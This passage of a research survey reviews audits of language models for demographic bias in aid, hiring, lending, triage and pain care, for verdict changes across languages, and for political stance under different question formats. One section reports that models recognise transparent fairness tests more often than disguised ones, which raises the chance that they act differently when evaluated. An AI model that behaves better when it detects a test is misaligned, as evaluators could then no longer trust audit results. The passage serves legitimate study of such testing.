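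For the ranking and money tasks, Lukk used transparent prompts, which repeated one appeal under several names, and disguised prompts, which gave each name a different appeal and balanced the appeals across groups over the whole set of prompts. When race was the only difference, the median model split the money equally in every transparent prompt. It did so in only 2% of disguised prompts. The average gap between White claimants and other groups was $36 in transparent prompts and $121 in disguised ones.

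Lukk concludes that transparent tests understate bias. That may be true, but these figures probably exaggerate the difference. They are averages of absolute gaps, which random variation tends to inflate, and the models' allocations varied much more when the appeals differed. Lukk didn't include a placebo test, with different appeals but names all from one group, which would have shown how large a gap chance alone produces.

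The reason for the need mattered far more than the claimant's name. People whose troubles had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than people who had caused their own, for example by quitting a job. People who had caused their own troubles received $691 more than people with a stigmatized cause, such as heavy drinking. In this last group, those who said they were taking corrective action, such as getting treatment, received $795 more than those who didn't. Many people judge need in the same way, but the experiment can't show whether an aid program should, because that is a moral question.

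### Hiring, lending and medical triage

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, and the open-weight Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. For each field, they combined 12 applications with 40 names. The models rated an application from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four applications, with ties allowed.

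Before collecting data, Vohra and Ravikiran chose to test mainly whether the difference between Black and White job applicants reversed between ratings and rankings. They found no reversal. The estimate was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.17, so this test alone couldn't rule out a reversal as large as Lukk's. None of the 36 planned comparisons, covering four groups, three fields and three formats, was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

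The ratings still contain a hint of the advantage Lukk reported.

| Field | Rating of Black applicants minus White applicants | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.047 points | 0.002 to 0.092 |
| Lending | 0.045 points | 0.016 to 0.074 |
| Triage | 0.003 points | −0.015 to 0.021 |

The lending result is about three standard errors from zero, which would look convincing if it were the only comparison. A small advantage in hiring and lending ratings is plausible, about half the size of Lukk's 0.09. It had little effect on yes-or-no hiring decisions, where the models shortlisted Black applicants 0.2 percentage points less often than White applicants (interval −0.5 to 0.2).

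An applicant's place on the list had a larger estimated effect than race or sex. The first-listed applicant gained 0.11 places in the ranking, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic difference. But the gap between these two effects is within the margin of error, so position may not really have the larger effect. Shuffling the list gives the advantage to a random applicant, while alphabetical order would always give it to people with surnames early in the alphabet, which might benefit some ethnic groups more than others.

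### How small a bias the audit could detect

Vohra and Ravikiran checked their method by planting differences of known size in the triage rankings and trying to recover them.

| Planted difference | Recovered difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The method reliably detected the two larger differences but couldn't distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. The disputed ranking penalty is about the same size as those smaller differences.

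The equivalence bounds are stronger evidence. If the whole 90% interval lies within a limit chosen in advance, they rule out a difference as large as that limit. Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's results to set limits of 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 places for rankings. The interval for hiring ratings reached 0.084, just inside the limit, and the intervals for lending and triage ratings were also within it.

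For rankings, the audit ruled out a penalty as large as Lukk's in hiring, but not in lending or triage. The hiring result depended on 600 extra sets of four applications, which Vohra and Ravikiran added after seeing that the first 150 left too much uncertainty.

The bound in the hiring result applies only to Black applicants, so it doesn't rule out a penalty for Asian job applicants as large as the one Lukk found for Asian claimants in rankings.

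Vohra and Ravikiran also gave their five models the aid requests that Lukk had used. Both effects were in the same direction as Lukk's, but neither was clearly different from zero. Lukk's reversal may depend on something about the aid requests, and it may also come partly from a rule against ties, which Vohra and Ravikiran dropped.

### How unequal applications created a false bias

In one extra check, Vohra and Ravikiran repeated part of the hiring test with reworded instructions. Under one wording, Black applicants scored 0.32 points lower than White applicants. The way the researchers had assigned names to applications caused this gap, which looked like a large bias.

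The researchers had assigned the names in a fixed cycle, so each application was paired with only some of them. For example, if four names are assigned in turn to two applications, the first and third names always go to the first application, and the second and fourth to the second. If one application is weaker, the people whose names are assigned to it will look worse. In the reworded test, applications with Black names averaged 2.96 under the original instructions, and those with White names averaged 3.39.

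When the researchers compared Black and White names on the same applications, the effect of the new wording shrank to 0.01 points. They then gave every application an equal share of names from each group, and again found almost no effect. Unlike the full experiment, the smaller sample drawn for this check was not balanced.

### Whether models recognize the test

Models may behave differently if they recognize a fairness test. To check whether models recognized theirs, Vohra and Ravikiran started a new conversation with each model, showed it some of the requests it had received earlier, and asked what those requests had been for. They asked this both as an open question and with a list of possible purposes that included testing for fairness or bias.

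| The four applications | Tied in ranking | "Fairness test", chosen from a list | "Fairness test", in own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, with names from four races | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Identical except for a hobby or neighborhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different, with names from four races | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different, with names from one group | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The last row is a placebo, since those prompts contained no racial comparison. Models still chose "fairness test" from the list 74% of the time, so the list must have suggested the answer. The answers in the models' own words are better evidence, and they indicate that models recognize transparent tests but rarely recognize disguised ones. But models gave even these answers after the decision, so they don't show whether a model considered the request's purpose while ranking the applicants.

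Lukk suggested that models split money equally because they recognized a test of bias. The models Vohra and Ravikiran tested also rated applicants as equal when they differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, which suggests that these models do so whenever the qualifications are the same. But the models called those prompts fairness tests too, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

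A tie is the right answer for equally qualified applicants, whatever the model's reason for giving it. But a tie is weak evidence of how the model would treat real résumés, where no two are alike and it could give a Black applicant slightly less credit for similar experience. Disguised tests are closer to real résumé screening, but their results are noisier.

### Whether models notice what a name suggests

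A model might also pass a name test because it doesn't associate the name with any group, which Vohra and Ravikiran didn't check. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, checked this for social class, using Chilean surnames. Eight models first estimated how likely people with each surname were to have attended high-status schools and universities. Gemini 3.6 Flash's estimates were 62 percentage points higher for elite surnames than for common ones, and six of the other seven models also gave clearly higher estimates for elite surnames.

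The models then scored candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. The elite surnames made almost no difference. For five models, including Gemini, which had the strongest association, the effect was within 0.1 standard deviations of zero. The other three showed no consistent advantage for elite names. At least in this test, the models associated the surnames with elite status but did not consistently score candidates higher because of them.

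### Pain management

In the United States, patients from racial and ethnic minorities receive less treatment for pain than White patients. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested whether models repeat this pattern. They collected 58,080 responses from 17 models in 24 configurations, some with reasoning on and some with it off. The models assessed 50 cases written by a clinician and six written for the study. Each patient was a Black, White, Hispanic or Asian man or woman, and the case either stated the patient's race and sex or implied them with a name.

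In a pilot, the cases had included the patient's own pain rating, and the models copied that number in 61% to 100% of their answers. A biased model that copied the number would show no bias in its pain ratings, so Young and Matthews replaced the patient's rating with a description of how the patient behaved.

None of the 1,386 comparisons with White men was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. On the clinician's 50 cases, the tests ruled out a difference of more than a quarter of a point on the 10-point pain scale in 237 of 238 comparisons. A few differences remained significant under a weaker correction that covered only the comparisons within one model, and all of them favored Black patients.

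The evidence on opioids is less precise. The first stage of the study, with four models and six cases, could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often models offered an opioid. On the clinician's cases, all but 9 of 238 comparisons ruled out a 10-point difference. But nine of the 17 configurations tested on these cases offered White men an opioid at least 95% of the time, so they could not have offered one much more often to any other group.

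Young and Matthews also compared changes of identity with the noise floor by running each prompt with several seeds, numbers that determine a model's random choices. In the first stage, Ministral 3 changed its opioid decision 16% of the time when only the seed changed, and 9% of the time when only the name changed. The second comparison held the random choices fixed, so its lower rate doesn't mean that a new name made the model more stable. When both the name and the seed changed, the decision changed 19% of the time, only slightly more than with a new seed alone.

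In the first stage, Gemma 3 seemed to rate the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of White men. The study used two names for White men, Todd Walsh and Greg Baker. On average, the other groups scored 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh. Using only Greg Baker could therefore have produced a false finding that the model favors women and minorities. Young and Matthews didn't formally test the difference between the two names, so it may be noise.

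The recommended dose depended much more on the model than on the patient's identity. For White men in the clinician's cases, a small Llama model recommended the high opioid dose in 93% of its answers and Gemma 3 in 6%. A second copy of Gemma 3, run on another company's servers at higher numerical precision, recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often than the first. A hospital that audits one copy of a model can't assume that another copy will make the same decisions.

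### Whether race can be changed on its own

All these audits assume that a tester can change a person's race and leave everything else the same. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that this assumption rests on a misunderstanding of what race is. In her view, racial categories are a product of history, including slavery, segregation and immigration law, and they affect what schools people attend, where they live and how others interpret their achievements. She concludes that race is not a separate feature that a tester can change on its own.

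Kohler-Hausmann gives the example of a high-school diploma. A researcher can list one on both a Black and a White applicant's résumé, but an employer may read the two diplomas differently because segregation and neglect have left many Black neighborhoods with worse schools. Giving the Black applicant a diploma from a well-known, mostly White school doesn't solve the problem, because an employer may make other assumptions about a Black student who went there. She concludes that there is no race-neutral way to present the qualification.

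She also argues that treating two otherwise identical people differently isn't enough to show discrimination. An employer who rejects people with freckles treats them differently too, but few would consider this equivalent to racial discrimination. Explaining why race is different requires an account of its social meaning and of what is fair. Kohler-Hausmann still considers audit studies valuable, but she thinks they are persuasive because people already believe that the applicants deserve the same treatment, not because the experiment has isolated the effect of race.

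Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that these experiments change a signal of race, not race itself. An experimenter can't turn a forged painting into an original, but can change what buyers hear about it and see whether the price changes. If it does, this shows that authenticity affects the price, even though the value of authenticity is a social convention. A name on a résumé works the same way, as long as it reliably suggests a race and nothing else in the file reveals the applicant's race.

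The method fails when there is no clear limit to the signals that would have to change. Weinberger describes a play that restaged a 2016 debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, with a man speaking Clinton's words and a woman speaking Trump's. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton, partly because he smiled so much. But people judge a smile differently in a man and a woman, so a fair comparison might need a male Clinton who smiled less. The same question would arise for every other gesture.

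Name swaps in short applications are among the easier tests to run, because the model receives only the text and the tester controls all of it. Longer files are harder because changing the name can leave other strong signals of race in place, such as the mention of a historically Black college on a résumé.

Weinberger's reply explains how the experiment can detect an effect of race, but someone still has to decide whether that effect is unfair. If a model gives less credit for a diploma under a Black name, changing the name will reveal it. The model's defenders could say that its estimate of the school's quality was accurate, and its critics could answer that no employer should judge an individual by a group average. If the model gives both diplomas the same credit, it passes the test, even if one applicant earned theirs despite much worse schooling. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) warn that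 if researchers treat the effect of perceived race as equivalent to discrimination, their studies could establish or discredit claims in court.

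## Moral and legal verdicts in different languages

A tester can translate a case, ask for a verdict in each language and check whether the verdicts match. A good translation adds no facts, so the change of language seems irrelevant to the verdict, and in some legal systems it must be. But in moral questions, and in legal questions that don't name a country, the model may be able to infer something about the person asking from the language.

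### When language should make no difference

European Union law has 24 equally authentic language versions, so none automatically overrides the others. Canada gives the English and French texts of its federal statutes equal force, and Switzerland does the same for German, French and Italian. Hong Kong gave Chinese texts equal status with English ones in 1987, according to *Solving the Unsolvable* (2025). In these places, a person's rights can't depend on which version a judge reads, so a model's verdict shouldn't depend on which version it is given.

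The versions sometimes conflict, though. *The Multilingualism Paradox in EU Law* (Van der Jeught, 2025) recounts the 1967 case of Mr Van der Vecht, who worked in Belgium for a Dutch company and was seriously injured in an accident on the company bus. A European regulation determined whether Dutch insurance law covered him. The Dutch text referred to the firm by which workers "are normally employed", which seemed to exclude him, while the French text referred to the firm to which a worker is "normally attached". The European Court of Justice held that courts should not read a doubtful passage in one language alone, and relied on the meaning of the three non-Dutch versions that existed at the time.

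A model might reasonably deny coverage if it saw only the Dutch text and grant it if it saw only the French. The two verdicts would fail an invariance test even though the model had read each text correctly. The remedy is to show the model more than one version. Similarly, the court said in *Consorzio* (2021) that national judges need not compare all 24 versions but must bear in mind any divergences they know of.

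### When speakers may expect local norms

Moral questions are less clear. In one Reddit post, a couple staying with relatives shower together, and their hosts ask them to stop. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) reports that a model blamed the host who wrote the post when the model worked in English but excused her when it worked in Chinese, explaining that shared bathing can be awkward in Chinese family culture. Someone in Shanghai might want that advice, but the post doesn't place the family in China, and a Chinese speaker could be asking about relatives in Chicago.

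The language of a prompt can also affect which country's law a chatbot applies. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and Chinese without naming a country. When the models were told to give a single answer, 74.5% of replies to English prompts were based on American rules and 53.3% of replies to Chinese prompts were based on Chinese rules. An immigrant who writes in their first language could therefore receive a fluent answer about the wrong country's law.

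The language a case is written in is only weak evidence of where it takes place, so a tester should state the place. If the verdict still changes with the language, local norms are a much less plausible explanation.

### Moral verdicts in six languages

In an early study, *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2025), Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues found that models' agreement with human choices varied by language. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to other kinds of moral question. Its revised version, which includes models from 2026, covers 13 open-weight models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish.

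On dilemmas that came from English, a model's English verdict differed from its Spanish verdict 18% of the time, from its Russian verdict 20% and from its Chinese verdict 21%. It differed more often from the Arabic and Hindi verdicts. On dilemmas that came from Chinese, the closest pair was Chinese and English, which differed 18% of the time. These rates include any disagreement the models would have shown if asked twice in the same language.

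Some of the disagreement looks more like error than a difference in norms. In one example, a person explains that they stopped exercising with their trainer because she is taking a break after overworking herself. The model accepted this excuse in Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish, and gave no readable verdict in Hindi. In Arabic it called the decision unreasonable, with the explanation that the trainer could no longer train effectively and continuing with her would be pointless. That explanation supports stopping, so it contradicts the verdict.

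Farid and colleagues also compared the models with native speakers' majority verdicts, using weighted F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. The models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. If the right answers were evenly split between two options, a model that always picked the same option would score about 0.33. The Hindi result may therefore reflect models always giving the same answer, or giving unreadable answers, rather than a distinct moral outlook. On the Chinese dilemmas, the highest score was 0.51, in Russian. Random guessing would score about the same on a balanced set, so the order of the languages there means little.

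The reasoning varied less across languages than the verdicts did. Farid and colleagues had one model label the ethical theories in another model's explanations, and utilitarianism was the most common in every language except Hindi, where duty-based reasoning was. One expert checked 40 of the explanations, largely agreed with the labels for the reasoning steps, and gave similar scores for the ethical theories. But the instructions for some tasks named the theory to apply, which would make the reasoning more alike across languages. The explanations also came from a single model, Qwen3.5-27B.

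If models were adapting to local norms, their choices should follow the values of the people who speak each language. Farid and colleagues found little sign of this. The native speakers who judged the dilemmas had also answered a questionnaire on values such as care, fairness and loyalty. Concern for care didn't significantly predict the models' choices in any of the six languages, and in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi no value did. With only 194 dilemmas per language, the test could have missed weaker links, so it can't rule out that the models had learned each community's morality.

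### The language of the dilemma and the language of the reasoning

When a model judges an English dilemma in English and its Chinese translation in Chinese, both the text it reads and the language it reasons in change. Li and colleagues separate the two by also having models reason in Chinese about the English text and in English about the Chinese text. In their main example, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict he has dated for six months, unless she takes a paternity test.

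| Language of the dilemma | Language of the reasoning | Verdict on the parents |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | Wrong |
| English | Chinese | Not wrong |
| Chinese | English | Wrong |
| Chinese | Chinese | Not wrong |

An ordinary test compares only the first and last rows, so it can detect the reversal but not its cause. The first two rows present the same dilemma in English and differ only in the language of the reasoning, yet the verdict changes. The first and third rows differ only in the language of the dilemma, and the verdict stays the same. In this case, the reversal comes entirely from the language of the reasoning.

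For a whole set of dilemmas, let Y(a, b) be the share of narrators a model blames when the text is in language a and the reasoning in language b. With E for English and C for Chinese,

input effect = ½ (|Y(C, E) − Y(E, E)| + |Y(C, C) − Y(E, C)|)

reasoning effect = ½ (|Y(E, C) − Y(E, E)| + |Y(C, C) − Y(C, E)|).

Li and colleagues measured both effects in nine models from 2025, using 847 Reddit dilemmas and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese benchmark. On the Reddit dilemmas, the reasoning effect averaged 7.16 percentage points and the input effect 3.46. On those from the Chinese benchmark, the figures were 6.88 and 3.34. Reasoning in Chinese generally made the models more lenient.

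The reasoning language therefore had about twice as much effect as the text's language on the share of narrators blamed, but the two flipped similar numbers of verdicts. Averaged over the nine models, changing either one flipped about 18% of verdicts on the Reddit dilemmas. On the Chinese dilemmas, changing the reasoning language flipped 13% and changing the text's language flipped 16%. Flips caused by the text's language mostly canceled out, while about two-thirds of those caused by the reasoning language on the Reddit dilemmas went from blame to excuse.

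The two-to-one ratio of the reasoning effect to the input effect also depends partly on models that did not reliably reason in the language they were told to use. Ernie 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, had a reasoning effect of more than 20 points on the Reddit dilemmas, but it often reasoned in Chinese when told to use English. Among the six models that reliably followed the instructions, the reasoning effect was 5.17 points and the input effect was 3.54, a ratio of about 1.5.

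The instruction also changed more than the language. It told the model "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", which could prompt it to act out a Chinese person's views. In a small check with 30 stories, Li and colleagues told three models to answer in Chinese but keep the moral standards they would use in English. Ernie's flip rate fell from 50% to 37%, Qwen's from 29% to 25% and Claude's from 12% to 8%. The drops for Qwen and Claude amount to one story each, so the check is weak evidence. A better control would tell the model to play a native Chinese speaker but reason in English.

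Li and colleagues cite experiments in which bilingual people also judged dilemmas differently in a foreign language, often choosing the more utilitarian option. A model's shift may therefore resemble a human one, though the resemblance doesn't make either verdict right.

Li and colleagues also report that four of the nine models (44%) had a "hidden context-dependency", which a test using only the Reddit dilemmas would have missed. They divided each model's flips from changing the reasoning language by its flips from changing the text's language, and called a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 balanced. Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, GLM 4.6 and GPT-OSS were balanced on the Reddit dilemmas but fell below 0.8 on the Chinese ones, where the text's language caused most of their flips.

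The 44% figure depends on the choice of cutoffs. GLM counts as changed because its ratio fell from 0.84 to 0.73, while Magistral, a model from the French company Mistral, counts as consistent although its ratio fell further, from 1.04 to 0.83. Claude's drop from 1.00 to 0.59 is more convincing evidence of a change. The two sets also differ in topic and style, so culture may not explain the change.

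### Legal verdicts across languages

No published study appears to compare a model's verdicts on the same court case across language versions. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, with a task in four languages on whether clauses in online terms of service are fair. Across the study's tasks, the older Llama and Gemini models tested were generally more stable in English but not always more accurate. The study reports accuracy for each language, but not how often the verdict on a given clause changed between languages.

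A model can be equally accurate in two languages and still give different verdicts on many questions. If it is right on 60% of questions in each language, it could be right on the same questions in both, or as many as 80% of the questions could be right in one language and wrong in the other. This limits what can be learned about consistency from *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026), which put the same data protection questions to three models in English and Arabic. The differences in accuracy between the languages were small and went in both directions. Accuracy varied much more with the law being tested. The models were right on 89% to 93% of questions about the EU's data protection regulation, but only 29% to 46% of those about Saudi Arabia's.

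*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (Han and Kim, 2026) tests the application of rules more directly, though outside the law. Han and Kim asked models whether a helper in a support conversation had followed rules such as asking about the client's situation before giving advice. They kept the conversation the same but gave the rule in Korean or English. They also wrote each rule in pairs of forms with the same meaning, for example as a positive requirement and as a negative one. The table shows how often verdicts changed on short test conversations.

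| Model | Korean rule ↔ English rule | Equivalent rules in Korean | Equivalent rules in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7.9% | 3.8% | 5.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2% | 15.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 12.7% | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 20.9% | 24.3% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 15.4% | 11.5% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13.3% | 8.3% | 2.8% |

For three of the six models, rewording a Korean rule changed about as many verdicts as translating it did, or more. Every figure includes some noise, especially those for GPT-5.4 nano, which was the least consistent model when Han and Kim repeated identical requests.

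Negation caused some of the clearest errors. One rule, written in Korean, was that the counselor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counselor had summarized, then ruled that this violated the rule. It judged the positive version correctly in both Korean and English, and the negative version correctly in English. The wrong Arabic verdict on the exercise trainer may have had a similar cause. Statutes contain many negations and exceptions, so the same error could occur in legal verdicts.

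Stronger models may be more consistent. Claude Opus 5.5, which reasoned before answering, changed its verdict between the positive and negative forms in only 3.5% of cases in Korean and none in English. The other models did little or no reasoning, so the difference could come from reasoning, greater capability or both. Consistency also varies widely between models on political questions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in four languages to 97.9% of Swiss ballot questions, while a Mistral model did so for only 50%.

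### Translation error as a rival explanation

A verdict may change because the translation changed the case. Li and colleagues told their translating models to adapt the Reddit posts to Chinese culture where appropriate. YouTube became the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, and a text message became a WeChat message. These details set the story in China, where Chinese norms may well be the right ones to apply. Another post describes a sister-in-law who lives with her mother, and the Chinese version adds that she is about sixty, which could affect how a reader judges her.

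The adapted translations can't explain the effect of the reasoning language, because that comparison uses the same text in both conditions. They could explain part of the effect of the input language. When Li and colleagues used Google Translate instead, the average shift between all-English and all-Chinese conditions fell from 5.6 points to 2.6. The difference was not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether the adapted translations exaggerated the shift.

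Back-translation is a common way to check a translation. A second translator, who hasn't seen the original, translates the text back into the first language, and the tester compares the result with the original. This catches many omissions and reversed meanings, but it misses some errors. For example, "consideration" in English contract law means what each side gives in exchange for the other's promise. A careless translator might use the Spanish *consideración*, which usually means regard or thoughtfulness. The second translator would turn that back into "consideration", so the tester wouldn't see the error.

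Han and Kim back-translated their rules with two models, but Claude had written the rules and compared the results, and no person reviewed them before the experiment. A reviewer fluent in both languages can notice a wrong legal term or a change of tone that doesn't show up in a back-translation. Farid and colleagues had native speakers compare several translation systems on a sample before choosing one, and two bilingual reviewers checked a sample of Li and colleagues' translations. Neither check covered every dilemma, so individual reversals could still be due to translation errors.

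Translated legal terms need a reviewer who knows the law as well as the language. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to translate Taiwanese law questions into English and into the simplified Chinese characters used on the mainland. Claude had an official list of court vocabulary for the English version. In the simplified Chinese version, it tended to replace formal legal terms with everyday expressions. GPT-4o's average accuracy stayed similar, but its results in particular areas of law varied.

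Writing dilemmas separately in each language avoids translation, but the tester is then no longer comparing verdicts on the same case. Farid and colleagues say the dilemmas behind their native-speaker scores were written this way, so the low Hindi score could also mean that the Hindi dilemmas were harder. Laws with equally authentic texts in several languages partly solve this problem, because a tester can use the official texts and translate only the facts of the case. Lawyers would still need to check the provisions for conflicts like the one in Van der Vecht's case.

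## Political and policy positions across question formats

Researchers often measure a language model's politics with a questionnaire written for people. The best known, the Political Compass test, has 62 propositions and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A formula converts the answers into two coordinates from −10 to +10, one for economic views (left to right) and one for social views (libertarian to authoritarian). Several studies of early chatbots placed them on the libertarian left.

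Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues questioned this practice in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). They found that a model's measured position changed with the answer format and with paraphrasing. The models they tested are now old, but their objection is to the method. A model told to pick one of four answers will pick one, and the scoring formula will give it a position whether or not it has a settled view.

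### How the scoring can create a position

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked out the test's secret formula by submitting 372 sets of random answers to the website. Eighteen propositions affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one affects neither. Agreeing moves the economic score left on nine propositions and right on the other nine, so a model that agrees with everything will look moderate on economics. The social propositions split 31 to 12, so the same model will seem to lean one way on social issues. A model that always chose the first answer listed would score 4.36 points from the center on the social axis.

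To cancel out such habits, Debevc and colleagues reversed the order of the answers and of their labels and averaged over the four arrangements. A model that answers at random or favors a position on the list then scores zero on both axes, but a moderate model also scores near zero, as does one whose strong opinions offset each other. To distinguish these cases, the researchers checked how many individual answers pointed toward the libertarian left. On each axis, about 70% of Gemma 3 27B's answers did, compared with 50% for Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model. Since chance would also produce 50%, the smallest model's central score reflects a failure to respond to the propositions rather than centrist views.

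The full study tested eight open-weight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 14 languages. Each model answered in 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format and other features. Most leaned toward the libertarian left on average. Changing the language often moved a model's coordinate by 0.5 to 0.8 points, less than the 1.11 points produced by switching one typical economic answer from one extreme to the other. The shifts were also too small to change the order of the positions that models took when told to play different political characters.

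Setting the temperature to zero made each answer more definite but increased the effect of small changes in wording, so the answers were still unstable. A tester who used only one wording at temperature zero would not detect this instability.

The results also depend on the questionnaire. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, models agreed most with left-wing parties on a Swiss voter questionnaire but moved toward the center on Swiss referendum questions. One explanation is that models endorse progressive principles but are less likely to support concrete policies that have costs. Response habits also play some part, since two models voted "no" regardless of a proposal's political direction.

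### Twenty-four disputes, nine models

In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 specific issues, including the war in Ukraine, Kashmir and China's treatment of the Uyghurs. They first asked direct questions, then tried four other methods. Each method used three paraphrases, and the majority answer counted as the stance. In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue (55%), the stance stayed the same under every method.

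Two of the models couldn't answer the translated questions, so the last column compares the methods on the other seven.

| Method | Changed stances, all available models | Changed stances, same seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Add an argument for the other side | 45 of 216 (21%) | 27 of 168 (16%) |
| Add an argument for each side | 37 of 216 (17%) | 25 of 168 (15%) |
| Ask in a language of the region | 30 of 126 (24%) | 30 of 126 (24%) |
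| Reverse the question | 27 of 216 (13%) | 15 of 168 (9%) |

The opposing argument changed the most stances in total, but translation changed them at the highest rate. Translation also had more chances to register a change, because a dispute between countries with different languages counted as changed if either translation produced a new stance.

Alali and colleagues also report that stances reversed across languages in 18 of 49 cases (36.7%). These cases cover only the seven issues with two local languages and the seven models that could answer in them. GPT-4o-mini, for example, supported Greece in the Aegean islands dispute when asked in Greek and Turkey when asked in Turkish.

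In the published results for the direct questions, at least one paraphrase produced the opposite stance in 42 of the 216 combinations. Some of the changes are probably noise, because the models ran at a temperature of 0.9 and nobody measured how often the majority answer changed when the same three questions were repeated.

Other changes may have been reasonable. GPT-5 said that demands for democracy were the main cause of the Arab Spring, then said the opposite after reading a short counterargument. That may show a weakly held view, but an argument can also be a good reason to change one's mind. Hwang and colleagues criticize research on language models for often confusing such persuasion with framing. Some of the reversed questions also weren't true opposites. For example, a model can say that the Palestinians are entitled to their land and that the Israelis are entitled to theirs without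 contradicting itself.

A stable stance is not necessarily well founded. DeepSeek, a model from a Chinese company, denied human rights violations in Xinjiang whether or not it was given a counterargument. The other eight models took the opposite position when asked directly.

### Loaded words and premises

People on opposite sides of an issue often use different words for it. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested whether a model's stance follows the user's vocabulary. They asked ten models questions on ten topics, set in the United States, Britain and Australia. In one pair of questions, "undocumented migrants" became "illegal immigrants" while the policy stayed the same. The models answered on a five-point scale or in free text, which other models scored.

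| Models | Stance reversed, multiple choice | Stance reversed, free text |
|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight models | 24.0% | 9.8% |
| Three closed models | 7.3% | 1.2% |

The closed models varied widely around their average. GPT-6 Luna reversed its multiple-choice stance in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. The free-text figure for the open-weight models is uncertain, ranging from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which model scored the answers.

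These rates include some noise, but noise wouldn't push answers in a consistent direction. In all ten models and both formats, the average stance moved toward the side whose vocabulary the question used. The mean gap between stances under the two vocabularies was 0.74 points on the five-point scale. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that contested terms aren't exact synonyms, since "illegal" describes the migrants differently from "undocumented". A model could reasonably comment on that difference, but the difference is a weak reason to support another policy.

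Premises had a larger effect, with a mean gap of 1.14 points. One version of a question might mention pressure on public services, and the other immigrants' contribution to economic growth. These results are harder to interpret because, in the multiple-choice format, the models rated their agreement with separate statements. Someone can consistently agree that immigration strains services and that it helps the economy, but the scoring would still record a gap.

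The researchers also gave the models short biographies of the user. Calling the user liberal rather than conservative moved the average answer by 0.83 to 1.48 points in the open-weight models tested, 0.61 in Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 in GPT-6 Luna. The user's race, gender, age and education had little effect. Gemini isn't in this comparison because it gave usable ratings for only 59% of the prompts with biographies, and it more often failed to answer when the user was conservative.

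### Ticked answers and written replies

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that the seven open-weight models' multiple-choice and free-text answers fell on the same side of an issue in 70.6% of matched cases. A questionnaire score may therefore be a poor guide to what a model writes in conversation.

In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) examined this gap using 4,600 posts by politicians from 23 countries, translated into English where necessary. Half the posts came from ruling parties or blocs and half from the opposition. For each post, a model answered five multiple-choice questions, such as whether it agreed with the post and whether it supported it. It also wrote a reply to the politician and a comment to accompany a repost. Another model labeled the written answers as support, opposition, neutral or uncertain.

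The researchers compared these formats in 2,000 cases with Gemma 3 12B. At least four of the five multiple-choice answers matched in 1,460 cases. Among those, the multiple-choice stance matched the reply in 59.8%, and all three formats agreed in 48.9% (714 cases, or 36% of the original 2,000).

Labeling errors explain some of the disagreement. People who checked 35 cases judged the label correct for 31 of the replies and 28 of the comments. Annotators who looked more closely at 30 inconsistent cases, each with three answers, found only three labeling errors, but 22 answers with weak or qualified agreement or disagreement. The model missed the post's main point in ten answers and refused to take a position in five, all multiple-choice.

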